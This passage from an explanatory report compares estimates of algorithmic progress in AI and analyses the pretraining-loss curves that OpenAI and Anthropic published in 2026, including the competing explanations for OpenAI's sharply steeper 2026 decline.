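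The estimates also cover different periods. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures rose roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier models. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. A fast rate for 2023 to 2025 therefore does not show that the estimate for 2012 to 2023 was too low.

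Scher's median of 16-fold and the 10-fold median that Ho, Denain and colleagues found with a similar method come closest to measuring the same thing. But both rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so errors in those estimates could affect both.

The table gives each rate as a yearly factor, with the range in brackets where the researchers gave one. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals, some show the spread between methods, and some reflect the researchers' personal uncertainty.

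| Source | Held fixed | Period | Yearly factor | What the rate includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity on PTB and WikiText | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining methods and data |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | Public model recipes and datasets in small pretraining runs |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Capability on a combined scale | Up to 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Pretraining, data and some post-training, without known distilled models |
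| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct method | Capability on a combined scale | Up to 2025 | 10 (2 to 400) | Catch-up progress |
| Scher | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | Catch-up progress, with post-training, distillation and tuning to benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Capability in general | Recent years, as of 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |
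| Amodei | Capability in general | As of 2025 | 4 | Cost of training, apparently including hardware |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 3 | Cost of running open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13 | Price of use, including hardware and competition |

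## What the loss curves of frontier developers show without their compute

Benchmark scores replaced perplexity partly because the largest developers stopped reporting it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of most of their main models, with each company using its own fixed text. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. Either faster algorithmic progress or larger training runs could explain this, and neither company gave the training compute of each model, which would be needed to separate the two.

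### OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5

OpenAI's figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and released OpenAI's record as a first step. The losses are for base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training.

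According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (perplexity 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5). A later model, which OpenAI credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76 (2.1). These perplexities are far below any score on PTB or WikiText because the models were tested on computer code, which is repetitive and follows strict rules.

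Most of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The one exception in the flat period is GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, with a loss of about 0.876, which Mowshowitz attributes to its larger size. OpenAI did not match that loss with a regular model until GPT-5.5 in 2026. The series therefore includes at least one model whose lower loss probably came from more compute.

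### Private code as a test

Every model in the series predicted the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Because this code is private, it should not appear in text collected from the web, so leaks like those that affected WikiText are much less likely. Outsiders still have to trust that OpenAI kept the test files, and near-copies of them, out of its training data.

The test does not cover ordinary prose, factual knowledge or most other kinds of text. A developer who puts more code into the training data will probably get a lower loss on this test for the same compute, even if the model gets worse at predicting novels. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, criticised the chart on these grounds, since developers have trained recent models with more focus on code.

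OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. This affects the exact loss values more than comparisons between models, because OpenAI tests all of them on the same passages. But a small sample could, by chance, contain too much of the kind of code that recent models predict best.

### Seven times as steep

Two days after OpenAI's publication, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the fit placed in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. These rates correspond to falls in perplexity of about 2% and 14% a year.

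The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain because the earlier slope is so small. If the loss had fallen by 0.039 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now says that the fall became roughly 4 to 10 times as fast, depending on how the trend is fitted. Even a fourfold increase is large, but the steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models.

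### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 work on scaling laws. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the published loss curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the models before it.

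METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The two companies' loss values are not comparable, because each company measured loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes are comparable, and only roughly. If one company's code has twice as much reducible loss per token, the same percentage improvement will produce a slope twice as steep. The timing of a bend is easier to compare than its size.

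### The missing premise

If the test is sound, a faster fall in loss on these curves shows that effective compute grew faster. Concluding that algorithmic efficiency grew faster also requires knowing that growth in physical compute did not speed up enough to explain the change.

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model to a loss of 0.90. A year later, the developer publishes a new model with a loss of 0.80. Reaching that loss with the old methods would have taken ten times the first model's compute.

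| What happened during the year | New model's compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | New loss | Halving time of required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a larger run | 10^26 | 1 | 0.80 | No progress |
| Only better methods | 10^25 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.6 months |
| Some of each | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 7.2 months |

A chart of loss against date would look the same in all three cases, even though they range from no algorithmic progress to progress more than twice as fast as the eight-month estimate. A chart of loss against compute would distinguish them, because the model from the larger run would lie on the old methods' curve, while the other two would lie below it. On the day OpenAI published its data, Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

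Without compute figures, the flat years are also consistent with rapid algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the required compute every eight months, a developer that keeps its loss at 0.90 needs only an eighth of the compute two years later. OpenAI may have used some of its savings between 2023 and 2025 this way, to make models cheaper instead of better at predicting text.

### How much compute would explain the fall?

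A rough estimate of how much faster effective compute might have grown requires an assumption about how quickly loss on OpenAI's code falls with compute, which only OpenAI knows. One possibility, from the 2020 scaling law, is that ten times the compute lowers loss by 11%, with no irreducible part. Another is that 0.5 of the loss is irreducible and ten times the compute removes 19% of the rest, as in the transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

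Both calculations start from a loss of 0.90, close to that of OpenAI's models in late 2025. For comparison, they use fivefold yearly growth in physical compute and a 2.8-fold yearly gain from better methods, which multiply to about 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

| | 11% of the whole loss | 19% of the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in loss expected from 14-fold growth | 0.11 | 0.09 |
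| Growth in effective compute implied by a fall of 0.022 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Growth in effective compute implied by a fall of 0.156 | 43-fold | 220-fold |
| Growth in physical compute needed if methods gain 2.8-fold | 15-fold | 80-fold |
| Gain from methods needed if physical compute grows fivefold | 9-fold | 44-fold |

By this standard, the flat years are at least as unusual as 2026. OpenAI's loss fell at about a fifth to a quarter of the expected rate in those years, then 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as expected in 2026. The 2026 fall therefore looks more exceptional when compared with 2022–2025 than with the longer historical trends.

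But the last two rows show that the fall could still require a large change in compute or methods. With the first slope, a 15-fold increase in compute over a year would be enough without any speed-up in methods, and such an increase is plausible for a company that had postponed a larger run. The second slope would require an 80-fold increase. The conclusion therefore depends on the irreducible loss on the test code almost as much as on the missing compute figures.

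In Anthropic's one disclosure about its compute, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, 机器之心 reports. These include models that advanced the frontier of capability.

The limit rules out enormous training runs as the only explanation for Anthropic's recent results. It doesn't establish a rate of algorithmic progress, because a company could increase its compute ninefold, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, without exceeding the limit. It also covers only released models, so it doesn't apply to the internal model from November, where the loss dropped sharply.

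### Delayed work arriving together

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw argues that public information already explains most of OpenAI's break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years, so it still had room to do so once it solved the problems.

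On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated research and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. By outside estimates, a very large training run takes three to four months, so the schedule is possible if some runs overlapped. gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming it is certain, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

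Unlike the extra compute in this explanation, the delayed research counts as algorithmic progress, but most of that progress was made in earlier years. If researchers found improvements at a steady pace from 2024 to 2026 and OpenAI first used them together in one new base model, loss would drop suddenly even though the pace of discovery had not changed.

According to OpenAI, methods played a large part in the fall in loss. Its post says that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which implies that one has just happened. OpenAI knows the compute figures, so its view deserves some weight, but the post doesn't specify how much of the fall came from methods or when researchers found them.

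### AI systems helping with the research

Another possibility is that AI systems now do enough research work to speed up the discovery of better methods. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), written ten days before OpenAI released its curve, puts the speed-up from AI labour so far at about twofold. That estimate draws on METR's study of research at Anthropic, not on pretraining loss.

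If doubling the speed of research also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, an eight-month halving time would fall to four months, which is an eightfold gain a year. With fivefold growth in physical compute, effective compute would grow 40-fold, close to the 43-fold growth in the first column above. So a twofold speed-up from AI could explain the 2026 slope about as well as gw's postponed scale-up, but it would not explain why the loss was so flat before.

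Direct evidence for this explanation is difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Davidson also considers that progress may simply have become easier for a while, for example because of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist makes this point more strongly in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody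 credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because AI agents were too weak then, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

That objection applies to capability scores but not to base-model loss, since reinforcement learning for reasoning comes after pretraining. The comparison between companies is more relevant, because researchers at both could use AI assistants in 2026. If the assistants were the main cause, both loss curves should bend at around the same time. Both seem to bend, which gives the explanation some support, but the clearer break at OpenAI suggests that something specific to that company also contributed.

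### A change in the measurement

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.

If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on the test code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.94 in the new units. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.03 instead of less than 0.01. Part of the flat period could be an artefact of the tokenizer change, and correcting for it would make the earlier slope steeper and the break smaller. But this change happened in 2024, so it can't produce a break in 2026. A break then would require another change in the tokenizer or the test, and there is no public evidence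 of one.

Ord suspects more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. A larger share of code in the training data is still the most likely distortion, because it could have lowered the loss on this test exactly when OpenAI adopted a new base model. A study of open models gives some evidence on whether the choice of code matters.

### Better models at the same loss

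In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the base-model losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov computed the losses on code, web text and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted them for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which set Ivanov used.

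This suggests that testing on code is less of a problem than Ord feared. It is only indirect evidence about OpenAI, since a company that suddenly changed its training mix could still depart from the pattern in these 19 models. Ivanov also found weaker correlations between some individual datasets, and OpenAI used only one dataset.

Ivanov mainly wanted to measure how much models improve without a lower loss. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale built from many benchmarks, from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

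The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov divides the yearly gain in capability at a fixed loss by this rate and concludes that it is 52% as large, with an interval of 35 to 75%. About half of the improvement would then not show on a chart of pretraining loss. Ivanov acknowledges that the figure may not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could differ a good deal between companies.

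Individual models show the same gap. The scores here are on AECI, the capability index in Anthropic's reply, and oaoage lists them alongside OpenAI's losses:

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points above GPT-4o with essentially the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan explains that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but hardly changed the loss.

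### Why capability scores did not bend in 2026

If a lower loss makes a model more capable, the break in OpenAI's loss should also appear in its models' capability scores. METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. ECI scores did start rising faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, Techkoll reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem or correct a mistake. Improving either can raise benchmark scores. The two capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they combine both kinds of improvement.

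Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's score rises by 15 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 13 of those points come from better use of output tokens and 2 from a lower pretraining loss. In 2026, 5 come from better use of output tokens and 10 from a lower pretraining loss. Pretraining's contribution grows fivefold, but the score rises by the same amount.

METR calls the explanation a hypothesis and published it in a research note that received less review than its usual reports. It holds only if gains from output tokens slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up, which is possible but somewhat convenient. Researchers could test it by giving every model the same small limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should have risen more slowly than the indices before 2026 and faster afterwards.
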